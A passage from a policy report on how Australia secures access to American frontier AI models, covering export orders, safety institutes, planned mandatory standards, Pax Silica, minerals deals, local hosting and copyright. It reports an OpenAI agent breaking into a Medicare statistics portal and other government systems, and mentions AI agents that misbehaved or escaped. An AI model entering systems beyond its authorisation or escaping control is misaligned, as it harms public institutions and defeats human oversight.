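Australia's most useful channel is probably the one between ASD and the NSA, its closest American partner. The NSA director decides which models the June executive order covers, so the NSA has a large say in which models Washington restricts. It also understands what ASD would use them for, and is likely to give an Australian objection a better hearing than export officials who have never worked with ASD. But the NSA did not issue the June letter, and it cannot grant an exemption from such a letter.

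These agencies mostly publish advice for organisations that use AI or must defend themselves against it. Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026) reported on 23 June that ASD had joined other agencies in warning about AI-powered attacks. At the time, Commerce's order still kept Mythos 5 from defenders in both countries.

The Five Eyes agencies have also produced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance on AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July, ASD (2026) urged Australian organisations to read it for its advice on designing, deploying and operating such systems safely. With shared guidance, each country doesn't have to write its own, and suppliers have one set of expectations to meet. However, organisations can only apply the guidance if they can get the AI systems it covers.

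### The safety institutes

The industry minister, Tim Ayres, announced Australia's AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute* described the institute's job as monitoring new risks and advising regulators, businesses and government agencies. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said the institute would start work in early 2026 and join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which governments share expertise in testing models.

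The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The US institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, is part of the Commerce Department, so the network is the only regular channel in the table that connects Australian officials with the department behind the June letter. But the centre only tests models, and BIS, another part of Commerce, controls exports. A good relationship with the centre might help Australia learn that its testers are worried about a model, but the centre cannot promise that Australians will keep access to that model.

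Britain has gained more than Australia from this kind of cooperation. In April 2024 it signed an agreement with the United States on testing models, and its institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards, though its staff were still subject to the June order. No similar agreement between the Australian and American institutes appears to be public. Australia's institute was only months old in June 2026, so it had little to offer a developer that needed an experienced tester.

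Officials can speak more freely at semi-official meetings, known as Track 1.5 dialogues, where they join outside experts without negotiating for their governments. The United States Studies Centre's *Shaping the future of AI* reports on one that the centre held in Canberra in May 2026 with the foreign affairs and industry departments. Participants can suggest ideas to the governments but can't commit them to anything.

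### The Technology Prosperity Deal

A bilateral agreement on AI might have given Australia something firmer. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Closes Billion-Dollar Deals with Australia* (2025), Trump and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese met in October 2025 and "agreed to develop and launch" a Technology Prosperity Deal, with joint initiatives and investment in AI, quantum and other critical technologies. They signed an agreement on critical minerals the same day, but more than a year later, no signed text of the technology deal appears to be public.

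Britain signed its own Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States in September 2025. Three months later, the United States suspended it over trade issues that had little to do with joint research on AI. American officials were reportedly frustrated with Britain's digital services tax and food safety rules.

An Australian deal could run into the same trouble. In the White House fact sheet, the promise to develop one appears two lines below a passage about American beef's access to the Australian market. A deal could still be worth having for the research money and the regular meetings between officials who work on AI. But to protect its access to models, Australia would need a separate promise of notice that stayed in force during a trade dispute. Washington would have little reason to agree, because the threat of suspension helps it in trade talks.

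### Australia's mandatory standards

While Australia was asking for access to American models, it was also preparing to regulate the companies that make them. On 15 July 2026, the Albanese Government's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI. Much of the detail concerned large data centres, whose owners would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and reduce their demand on it when necessary. The government also said that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control.

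White & Case's *Australian AI Update* called the move from voluntary to binding standards a reversal of policy. The National Cabinet (2026), made up of the prime minister and the state and territory leaders, discussed the plan on 26 August, while the Five Eyes ministers were finishing their meeting in the same city. The federal government intends to pass the laws in early 2027.

The proposals for frontier models became much stricter after an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal and three other government systems in June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), OpenAI learned of the incident in August but did not tell the government until mid-September, when it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Albanese said the agent had apparently obtained no personal details. The delay probably did more than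 the breach to persuade ministers that they could not rely on companies to volunteer information.

On 10 November, Albanese announced a new regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, as Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported. Bot Mutiny lists six duties that the government is considering for AI companies:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
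- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes

The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister's department led a review of the OpenAI incident, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, and the government has accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Another is to explore exchanging staff with frontier developers.

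The leading developers already publish safety frameworks and let some outsiders test their models, so several of the duties would mostly turn existing practice into law. Rapid notification and penalties for failing to notify would be bigger changes.

### Where Australian and American rules could collide

On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. His officials have still delayed releases and helped choose who gets the newest models. Both governments want to examine powerful models, but Australia plans to do so under a statute, while the United States relies on unpublished arrangements backed by the possibility of an export order.

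Independent evaluation could create a practical conflict between the two countries' requirements. Suppose a developer gives a new model to the US government on 1 March, to trusted partners on 31 March and to the American public on 14 April, and Australia's institute needs two weeks to test the model before Australians can use it. If the institute counts as a trusted partner, it can start on 31 March and finish by the public release on 14 April. If it doesn't, it has to start on 14 April, and Australians get the model on 28 April at the earliest. The Australian government has not said whether evaluation must come before release, and the American framework is secret, so a developer cannot yet tell whether it can comply with both.

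Companies might also respond to Australian rules by delaying product launches there. Several American firms have done this in the European Union, a much larger market. According to the Lowy Institute's article, AI companies are counting on growth in wealthy countries such as Australia, which gives them a reason to accept its conditions, but such rules work better when groups of countries adopt them together.

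US officials do not appear to have publicly demanded changes to the planned AI standards, but they have been openly hostile to foreign technology rules in general. In August 2025, Trump threatened to raise tariffs and restrict exports of American chips to countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. He did not name Australia, but the threat matters to Canberra because it linked a country's access to American hardware to how it regulates American technology companies.

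In November 2026, Trump also threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas. The tax could affect the same projects as Australia's standards, though the threat was not a response to them. Australia wants American companies to build there on its terms, including paying for their own power, while Trump wants them to build at home. Companies such as Microsoft and AWS, which have promised billions for Australian sites, would have to consider both governments' demands. The Lowy Institute notes that if the data centres went elsewhere, Australians could still use American models from abroad, but Washington could cut off that access more easily.

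A few days after these remarks, Wong told parliament that she welcomed investment in frontier AI on "terms that work for all Australians" and that the race to develop it should not reward "speed over prudence". Reuters' *Australia to treat AI as key foreign policy challenge* (2026) described the speech as part of a wider change in foreign policy, which also includes concern that AI gives foreign actors new ways to interfere in Australia's democracy. Wong's position on regulation is plainly different from Trump's, though her quoted remarks do not mention him.

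### Restrictions on Chinese AI

The two governments are closer on Chinese AI, although they restrict it in different ways. On 4 February 2025, Australia's home affairs department ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from government systems and devices and block their use. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the decision was based on the risk to government systems, not the company's nationality. This single order covered most of the federal government but left businesses and private citizens free to use DeepSeek.

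American restrictions on DeepSeek came from many separate bodies. The US Navy told its personnel in January 2025 not to use it, and Texas banned it from state government devices the same month. Congress later used the defence act for 2026 to make the Pentagon remove the company's AI from its systems. The rules for American officials therefore depended on their agency or state, whereas Australia set out the rule for its whole government in one document.

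The United States also tries to limit the use of Chinese AI hardware in other countries. In May 2025, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export law, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. An Australian data centre that installed Ascend chips could therefore face American penalties even if it complied with Australian law. Australia's DeepSeek order, by contrast, applies only to its own agencies.

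Private companies in both countries can still download Chinese open-weight models and run them on their own machines without sending their data to China. Such a model is one of the better fallbacks for an Australian business if Washington cuts off an American one again. If the United States asked Australia to extend its DeepSeek ban to the private sector, agreeing would mean giving up that fallback, so Australia could reasonably ask for a firmer promise of access to American models in return.

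## Pax Silica and the supply of AI hardware

The threat of American penalties may stop an Australian data centre from buying Chinese chips, but the equipment it buys instead still depends on minerals from China. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of governments that want to make the AI supply chain more secure, from mines to finished models. The seven original signatories were Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

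Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next. India signed in February 2026, sooner than Bhandari had expected (*India Signs the Pax Silica*, 2026). The European Commission signed for the EU in June. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August. About 10 other countries had signed only the AI Opportunity Statement, a looser document on expanding access to AI that has 35 signatories in all.

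Pax Silica's membership differs from that of older alliances. It includes India and Qatar but not Canada, which belongs to Five Eyes. Critics have complained about the absence of Canada and Mexico, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, published by the think tank ORF America.

### What the members signed

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a short statement of shared aims, in which the signatories say what they "encourage", "believe" and "intend". It creates no duties between them, whereas a treaty such as ANZUS does, even if those duties are vague. It also names no goods to withhold, unlike a common control list such as Wassenaar's, which names the goods that members have agreed to control. Nor does it name any country to withhold goods from.

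On denying technology, they favour working together on "the enforcement of our respective policies" for sensitive technologies. The word "respective" leaves each government to enforce whatever rules it already has. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduced an earlier, firmer version, which referred to "coordinating" enforcement and to keeping technology from "countries or entities of concern". Neither phrase is in the copy on the Lithuanian government's website. The softer wording may have made it easier for more governments to sign.

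The members say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, including frontier models. Australia could cite this passage when asking the United States for access. But the members commit only to try, and the declaration does not define "trusted partner."

The second Pax Silica summit took place in Washington on 25 June 2026, while a Commerce Department order still barred every foreign national from Anthropic's two newest models. A State Department representative told The National (2026) that American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that the coalition was built on that understanding. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, did not respond to the newspaper's questions about Anthropic. The day after the summit, the Commerce Department let more than 100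 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, but no organisation from a partner country.

### Australia's place in the chain

Pax Silica covers nearly everything AI needs, including energy, shipping and undersea cables. Australia's role varies a lot between stages of the supply chain.

| Stage | Suppliers that are hard to replace | Australia's role |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals and refining | China, especially for refining | Mines many minerals and is starting to refine more of them |
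| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Very small |
| Advanced chips | United States for design, Taiwan and South Korea for manufacturing | Buyer |
| Data centres | American cloud companies | Host, with land and electricity |
| Frontier models | United States | Buyer |

Australia therefore sells at the start of the supply chain and buys at the end. Madeleine King, the resources minister, described how this works for gallium, a metal used in electronics, in *Press conference launching gallium project*. Most products that contain gallium come from Japan, South Korea and the United States, so Australia will send them the refined metal and buy back finished goods. The arrangement depends on those countries continuing to trade freely with Australia, because Australia has no factory that could turn the refined metal into chips.

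### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the seven original members plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that the declaration aimed to strengthen efforts against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

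The governments agreed to coordinate how they protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. They also proposed five working groups, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Four would cover innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, cooperation on supply chains, and secure industrial hubs. The fifth, on technology security and resilience, could be useful for export controls. For example, if officials in Singapore stopped a shell company from buying restricted chips, the group could warn Australia before the company approached a supplier in Sydney.

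So far, the governments have made only a political commitment to coordinate, without settling how they will do it. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) noted that the declaration imposed no immediate trade restrictions. Published accounts do not describe any duty to refuse exports, or any guarantee that members can buy chips or use AI models.

The declaration changed little, judging by BIS's new chip rule, which took effect four days after the signing. Under the rule, companies generally need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Qatar or the United Arab Emirates. These three of the nine partners had promised to protect American technology but still needed case-by-case permission to receive it. Australian buyers have easier access because of BIS's country lists, not because of anything Australia signed in San Francisco.

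### The draft letter about choosing sides

In August, the State Department had been considering a harder line. Reuters reported on a draft letter that would have warned countries that Washington would exclude them from its coalition if they also joined China's rival grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (Martina, 2026).

The draft letter was for the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement, and it did not mention China by name, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". In late August, Al Manassa reported that the department had not sent the letter, and no public account appears to confirm that it has done so since.

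The reported draft was a request for governments to stay out of a rival Chinese organisation, not to stop selling minerals to China or buying Chinese models. This was narrower than headlines about picking sides suggested. The distinction matters most for Kazakhstan, a possible source of critical minerals and the only country known to have joined both groupings, as Outlook Business noted. Kazakhstan could leave the Chinese organisation and still export all its minerals to China. Australia was not a member of that organisation, so complying with the letter would have required no change.

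Expulsion is also a weak threat unless membership is valuable. Bean warns that partners need to see clear benefits, and so far there have been few. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who considers Pax Silica "good" and "overdue", said in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026) that many governments already worried about relying too much on the United States. He also questioned whether they should bet on Trump's policies, which may not last. The threat would be much stronger if Washington made chip licences depend on the choice, but the reported draft concerned only participation in Pax Silica.

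### The critical minerals framework

Australia's most substantial hardware agreement with the United States predates Pax Silica. On 20 October 2025, Trump and Albanese signed a framework on mining and processing critical minerals and rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In the framework, which the Australian government published as *United States-Australia Framework For Securing of Supply* (2025), each country agreed to take steps within six months to provide at least US$1 billion in financing for projects in the two countries.

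Other figures announced that day were larger because they measured different things. In *Historic critical minerals framework signed by President Trump and Prime Minister Albanese*, Albanese announced a US$8.5 billion "pipeline" of priority projects, which the two governments would only partly fund. The White House expected the governments to invest more than US$3 billion together, and valued the minerals in the ground at US$53 billion. That last figure is of little use for judging the agreement because it leaves out the cost of mining and refining.

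The governments also plan to protect new refineries from sudden falls in price. Suppose an Australian refinery needs $400 a kilogram to cover its costs, and the market price is $600 because China is restricting exports. If China resumes exports and the price drops to $250, the refinery loses $150 on every kilogram and may close. China could then restrict exports again. A price floor of $400 would keep the refinery open, although buyers or taxpayers would have to cover the difference. Australia and the United States have agreed to work towards "price floors or similar measures", but the framework sets no price.

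Under another provision, the two governments will try to strengthen their powers to review sales of mineral assets and to deter sales that threaten national security. This could prevent a Chinese buyer from acquiring a mine or refinery, but it would not stop the owner from selling its output to China.

The framework creates no legal obligations, and either country can leave with 30 days' notice. But the two governments are to meet within ten days if either asks in writing. Australia has no similar arrangement for AI models. If it had, it could have asked for a meeting on 13 June 2026 and expected one by 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic. American officials could still have refused to change anything, but they would have been expected to hear Australia's case while the order was in force.

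### Progress on the projects

By March 2026 both governments had announced more support than they had promised. The Australian government's *Ministerial communiqué between the governments of Australia and the United States* (2026) lists 11 projects, with US$1.4 billion in support from Australia and US$2.2 billion from the United States. The projects cover minerals including rare earths, nickel, graphite, magnesium and tungsten. Ministers also approved a joint work plan and set up a group to respond to supply problems, led by senior officials from the US energy department and Australia's industry department.

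Some of this money may never reach a project. In October 2025, the US Export-Import Bank issued seven letters of interest totalling more than US$2.2 billion, about the same as the American total in March. The bank uses a letter of interest to tell a company that it may offer a loan. It still has to examine the project and approve the loan, and the company may fail to raise the rest of the money.

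Final investment decisions are better evidence of progress because they commit a company to building. Two projects with Australian government support had reached that point by July. Arafura Rare Earths decided in May to build its Nolans project in the Northern Territory, which Albanese said would eventually produce 5% of the world's rare earths. The second project was a gallium plant at Wagerup in Western Australia (King and Farrell, 2026, *Albanese Government supports Wagerup critical mineral project*).

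The American company Alcoa will operate the plant beside its refinery, which turns bauxite ore into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Bauxite contains small amounts of gallium, so Alcoa can recover the metal without opening a new mine. The plant should produce 100 tonnes a year, about 10% of world demand. Work on the site began in August.

Three governments are funding the project. Australia offered up to US$200 million in October 2025, and by August 2026 its export finance agency had committed nearly $70 million, presumably in Australian dollars. King said the government had not yet decided how much more to provide through its strategic minerals reserve. The Pentagon is investing an estimated US$174 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *US Department of War investing $174m in Alcoa’s alumina refinery*. Japan paid half of the project's costs up to October 2025, and the Japanese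 trading company Sojitz is a partner.

The Australian government also helped with environmental approval. February emails from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026) describe plans to give Alcoa a short-term exemption in the national interest. The company would pay $55 million to repair the damage from earlier land clearing.

The plant could make a large difference to countries that cannot rely on Chinese gallium. King said that one country, which she did not name, supplied 98% of the world's gallium. If world demand is about 1,000 tonnes, the remaining 2% is only about 20 tonnes, and Wagerup would raise that to 120. Other countries need less than 1,000 tonnes because China's own factories use some of it, but they would probably still be short.

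However, gallium matters more to defence than to AI. Semiconductor Today mainly lists uses in radars, missile defence, satellites and thermal imaging. AI processors are made mostly of silicon, although some data-centre power supplies and optical connections contain gallium compounds. The Wagerup plant will therefore make Australia a more useful defence supplier, but Nvidia could keep making AI chips without it.

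### China's mineral controls and its objections

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, another metal used in electronics, in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States, one day after Washington announced new restrictions on chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to sell some products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. This would have applied Chinese law to goods made in other countries, much as the US foreign direct product rule applies US law to them.

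The following month, Beijing suspended for about a year the rare earths rule and the ban on gallium sales to the United States as part of a trade truce, though King still described gallium exports as banned in August 2026. A suspension that depends on relations between Beijing and Washington is of limited use to a manufacturer deciding where to buy its metal for the next ten years.

Licensing lets China choose whom to punish. It could approve gallium for a South Korean company and refuse it to a Japanese one, hoping that members of Pax Silica would blame each other or Washington. This would affect Australia indirectly, by making electronics from Japan more expensive or scarcer. China can also hurt Australia directly by buying less from it. In 2020, after the Australian government called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and coal.

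*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". It argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and leave the members' own companies with fewer customers. It contained no threat of retaliation.

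The declaration restricted no trade, so "blockading" is too strong a word for it. The complaint about costs is fairer, and the Wagerup gallium project is evidence for it. King said Australia would not usually have produced gallium, because companies could buy it freely on the world market. Three governments are now paying to produce something China used to sell cheaply. But they are doing so because China restricted its sales, so Beijing is partly responsible for the extra cost.

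### Whether Pax Silica can coordinate denial

Pax Silica has few officials to run it and little means of deciding what its members will refuse to sell, and an arrangement to withhold technology needs both. The United States deals with each partner separately, in what Bean calls a "hub-and-spoke model". The members do not appear to have set up a permanent secretariat, and they have announced no joint decision to refuse an export. Even with its tiny staff, CoCom had common lists and ruled on individual exceptions.

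In March 2026, the State Department said it intended to put US$250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Proposed investment from Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirati fund Mubadala could make the fund much larger. The United States and Australia have announced US$3.6 billion for the minerals projects under their bilateral framework, more than 14 times the State Department's planned contribution to the fund.

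The US State Department has invited bids to build a cargo-checking system that could help with enforcement. The system, starting in Panama, would compare customs declarations, shipping records and other data to find suspicious shipments. If a box of AI chips had one destination on its shipping documents and another on its customs form, an inspector could open it before it left port. Bean thinks this kind of tracking could support controls on both chips and minerals. The department proposed up to $50 million, but the public listing showed total funding of $0. In mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

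The San Francisco group also lacks two of the most important suppliers, as the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, did not sign the November declaration. Japan and South Korea did, so the working group on technology security could still coordinate controls on Japanese chipmaking tools and Korean memory chips. It could do little about the older Dutch machines that China most wants. American lawmakers who want tighter Dutch controls are relying instead on the threats in the MATCH Act, even though the EU joined Pax Silica in June.

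Australia's contribution to denying access to AI hardware would be modest. It could help most by passing on the names of suspicious customers that its data-centre operators turn away. Compiling a shared list of these customers would be a sensible first task for the working group on technology security. The ten governments could do this without signing a treaty or agreeing on a common control list.

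## How Australia tries to secure its access

Australia supplies minerals to the Pax Silica countries and has promised to protect American technology, but it has no guaranteed access to American AI in return. It could lose access in at least four ways. The US government could order a cutoff, as it did in June 2026. A developer could stop selling its best model in Australia, or raise the price once customers depended on it. Someone could cut the undersea cables that carry Australian requests to American data centres. In a chip shortage, American companies might serve their biggest American customers first.

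The table compares six strategies against these events. "Yes" means Australians would still have a working model, though perhaps a much weaker one than before.

| Strategy | Cost and time | US government order | Company's decision | Broken cables | Chip shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written access guarantees | Cheap, but probably years of negotiation | Only if Washington signs one and keeps to it | Yes, while the contract lasts | No | Only if the contract reserves capacity |
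| Running American models in Australia | Billions, mostly private; a very large site is due from 2027 | Only if Australians control the machines and the copy | Only if Australians control the machines and the copy | Yes | For a while, on installed chips |
| Hosting the training of American models | Billions, mostly private; companies want copyright law changed first | Probably not | Less likely to happen, but no protection if it does | Yes, if the site also runs finished models | For a while, on installed chips |
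| Building Australian models | A$4.5–5 billion over five years for a model behind the frontier | Yes | Yes | Yes | For a while, on installed chips |
| Using open-weight models | Usually free to download, plus hardware; weeks | Yes, for copies already in Australia | Yes, for copies already in Australia | Yes | For a while, on installed chips |
| Working with other middle powers | Shared costs; years | Partly, through non-American models | Partly, through more suppliers | Only for models running in Australia | Partly, if partners share computing power |

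### Running American models in Australia

At a parliamentary hearing on 18 September 2026, Abigail Bradshaw, the head of ASD, asked for frontier models to be hosted in Australia for "additional resilience", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026). Chris Crozier of the Defence Department said the armed forces had to be "100 per cent capable", particularly in a conflict. His department was very cautious about AI tools in foreign countries because they might leak information or have a "kill switch" that Australia did not control.

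Local hosting would do more to address Bradshaw's worry about the connection to the United States than Crozier's worry. Suppose an American company runs a model for ASD in Canberra, and an enemy cuts the cables across the Pacific. An analyst could still use the model because her requests only travel across the city, as long as the software doesn't need to check her account with a computer in Virginia. The company can test this in advance by disconnecting the site for a day. It could also legally keep the model running, since a cut cable wouldn't make that illegal.

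A US legal order could cut off access while leaving the cables, chips and weights intact. The American parent company would tell its staff in Canberra to switch the model off, or do it remotely. Australian courts might be able to help, but probably not within hours.

To keep using a model during an order, Australia would need to control the machines running it as well as have them on its soil. Its own staff would have to run the model on government hardware, the company could have no way to shut it down from abroad, and the contract would have to let Australia keep using its copy. Even then, the company could not send a newer version while the order was in force. This arrangement is realistic for the Australian Signals Directorate and perhaps for Defence, but most hospitals and banks will keep using a commercial service.

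In September Anthropic signed its first long-term Australian lease, at a site more than 200 kilometres west of Brisbane that the Singapore-based developer Zerra DC is building for about $30 billion (The Queenslander's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026)). Anthropic plans to run its Claude models there. The site has a planned capacity of 2.16 gigawatts and is due to start operating in 2027 (Kanchwala's *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* (2026)). That would be about one and a half times the capacity of all the data centres operating in Australia earlier in 2026. A site that big could serve customers across Asia, so Australians would need a contract to be sure of a share of its capacity.

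### Hosting training

Australian officials also want companies to train new models in the country. According to the Lowy Institute, the defence minister, Richard Marles, went to San Francisco around the start of September and asked Anthropic to find a "second home" in Australia.

At the hearing, Bradshaw said local training would bring "significant benefits for national security". She suggested the government could make companies give it early access to new models so it could test them and propose safety improvements. When AI agents misbehaved or escaped, ASD was "learning largely through media reporting" and voluntary conversations. Cameron Gifford, from the prime minister's department, said the government wanted "access and influence". Helen Wilson, from the industry department, hoped local training would bring Australian experts home, and said the AI Safety Institute had already recruited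 some from Silicon Valley.

Professor Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told The Queenslander that letting a foreign company train its models in Australia had "absolutely no benefit" for national security. James Paterson, an opposition frontbencher, took the opposite view and warned that Australia could miss out if it moved too slowly.

Walsh is right that hosting would not give Australia the right to use the finished model. The developer would own the weights and could copy them to the United States as soon as training ended. The benefits Bradshaw described would come from conditions the government attached to the project, and the government may not need a training site to impose them. It already plans to require independent evaluation by law. Xinhua reported that this duty would cover all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, so it does not appear to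 depend on where a company trains. But "absolutely no benefit" goes too far, because such a law is easier to enforce against a company with billions of dollars' worth of equipment in Queensland.

Training in Australia might also weaken the legal basis for a US order. Weights that a company produced in Queensland would not have been sent from the United States, so the Commerce Department could find it harder to treat them as an American export. This would help Australia little in practice, since the developer would still be an American company with most of its staff and customers under US law.

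The Strategist argues for hosting data centres on political grounds, saying Australia should become important enough to AI development "that the Americans need us as much as we need them". American companies are short of electricity. Merchant writes that a new data centre in Virginia can wait four to seven years for a grid connection, and that Australia has land, sunshine and security ties to the United States. Merchant adds that Australia's security rules for data centres are compulsory, while American rules are largely voluntary.

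Merchant also expects early investments to lock in the location of training for decades, which seems too confident. By Merchant's own figure, the computing power used to train frontier models doubles about every six months, which makes it sixteen times larger after two years. A site that could train a leading model in 2027 might be too small by 2029 unless its owner kept expanding it. The land and the grid connection would hold their value for longer than the chips.

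Hosting also uses a lot of electricity. A 2.16-gigawatt site running at full power all year would use about 19 terawatt-hours. The government's planned standards would require operators of large data centres to put as much power into the grid as they take out, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026).

### The copyright obstacle

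Developers train models on enormous numbers of copied books, songs, articles and images. Australian law has no general exception that lets them do this without permission, and in October 2025 the government refused to create one. Jenna Priestley of the Attorney-General's Department told the September hearing that copyright was the "key concern" of frontier AI companies.

In July 2026 Anthropic linked a $21.6 billion investment in Australia to certainty about copyright, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026). In September OpenAI said the law had to change before it would consider training models locally (Mediaweek, *OpenAI’s Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch*, 2026).

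Albanese had seemed to rule this out in July, when he rejected AI companies' demands for free training material, according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). Two months later, documents tabled in the Senate showed that his government was considering ways to allow it (Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026)). Under one option, artists could opt out of having their work used for training but would then receive no income from it. Under another, developers would have to sign deals with a substantial number of rights holders, but not all.

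Rights holders objected to reports that developers might get protection from lawsuits in exchange for paying into a fund. News/Media Alliance (2026) and other groups wrote to Albanese in October that this would amount to the exception the government had already rejected. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) warned in November that such schemes would end the market for voluntary licences.

The government responds that Australian artists have little control now, because a developer can train on their work in another country and then sell the finished model in Australia. Priestley said rights holders currently had "very limited control and payment", and that bringing the training to Australia would give the government more say over compensation. This is a fair point, but training in Australia only helps artists if the new law gives them more than they could negotiate for themselves. Those without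 a deal could end up with no payment and no right to sue.

A parliamentary committee on AI delivered its final report in late November, with more than 40 recommendations. The committee supported training frontier AI models in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do it, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. It also wanted developers to pay creators through a new mechanism and face penalties if they don't comply, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

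The opposition Coalition supports a change to copyright law, but the music industry still opposes one (Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026)). The industry wants AI companies to get licences instead (APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026)). A bill would have a good chance of passing because both main parties favour the change, but none of the committee's recommendations is law yet. In the meantime, companies can run finished models in Australia.

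### Merchant's case for managing dependence

In August 2026 Merchant, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that Australia cannot escape its dependence on American AI and should negotiate better terms for it. Merchant calls this "managed dependence" and sets two goals. Australians should be able to use the same models as Americans, without extra restrictions, and American companies should reliably provide computing power inside Australia for sensitive work. Australia would pursue these goals through agreements with the US government, AI developers and data-centre operators.

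Merchant wants the US government to exempt Australia from export controls on frontier models. The exemption would be part of the Technology Prosperity Deal that the two governments have promised to develop, and trade disputes could not affect it. The precedent is the AUKUS exemption for defence trade, which Australia obtained by matching American export controls. Merchant argues that if Washington trusts approved Australian companies with weapon designs, it can trust Australia to keep AI capabilities from reaching an adversary.

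In return, the United States would probably expect Australia to check who uses the models and punish anyone who passes them on. If Australia had had an exemption like this in June, the Commerce Department could have cut off other foreign users while approved Australian users kept Fable 5, provided that Anthropic could tell the two groups apart.

The AUKUS exemption is a weaker precedent than it looks, however. Congress required it by law, whereas a Technology Prosperity Deal would be a political agreement, and Commerce could still send a developer a letter that conflicted with it. Australia would need its exemption written into US regulations or, better, into a statute that also limited such letters. The AUKUS exemption also excludes a list of especially sensitive technologies, and Washington could easily put the most capable AI models on a similar list. Licence-free trade began three years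 after AUKUS was announced, and developers release several generations of models in that time.

The United States Studies Centre suggests a more modest, tiered system in which the strongest models might go only to national security agencies or to vetted organisations for defensive work. Washington is more likely to agree to this because it already shares intelligence with the Australian Signals Directorate. Ordinary Australian businesses would gain little from such a system.

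### Agreements with AI companies

Around the end of March 2026, Australia signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, its first with a frontier developer. According to Ayres and Charlton, Anthropic said it intended to support local researchers and work with Australia's AI Safety Institute on understanding the most advanced AI. The memorandum also lists possible work on skills, small businesses and government services. Merchant adds that it covers sharing economic data and forecasting what infrastructure AI will need. Neither account describes a promise to give Australia new models.

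Britain has memorandums with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Merchant considers them stronger than Australia's because each commits the company to deploying AI within the British government. They also give Britain a choice of three suppliers if one raises its prices or withdraws a product. But they only partly deal with supplying secure government systems, do not protect British businesses, and did not exempt Britain from the June order.

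Merchant wants Australia to negotiate with all three companies for more than Britain has. The Australian government would get new models at the same time as American users, including on its classified systems. Australian businesses would get the same models as American ones, at capped prices. The companies would presumably want something in return, such as large government contracts. A memorandum normally only records intentions, so Australia would be safer putting these terms in a purchase contract with penalties. This would protect it well if a company changed its mind, but no contract can make an American company disobey the US government.

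### Conditions for data-centre operators

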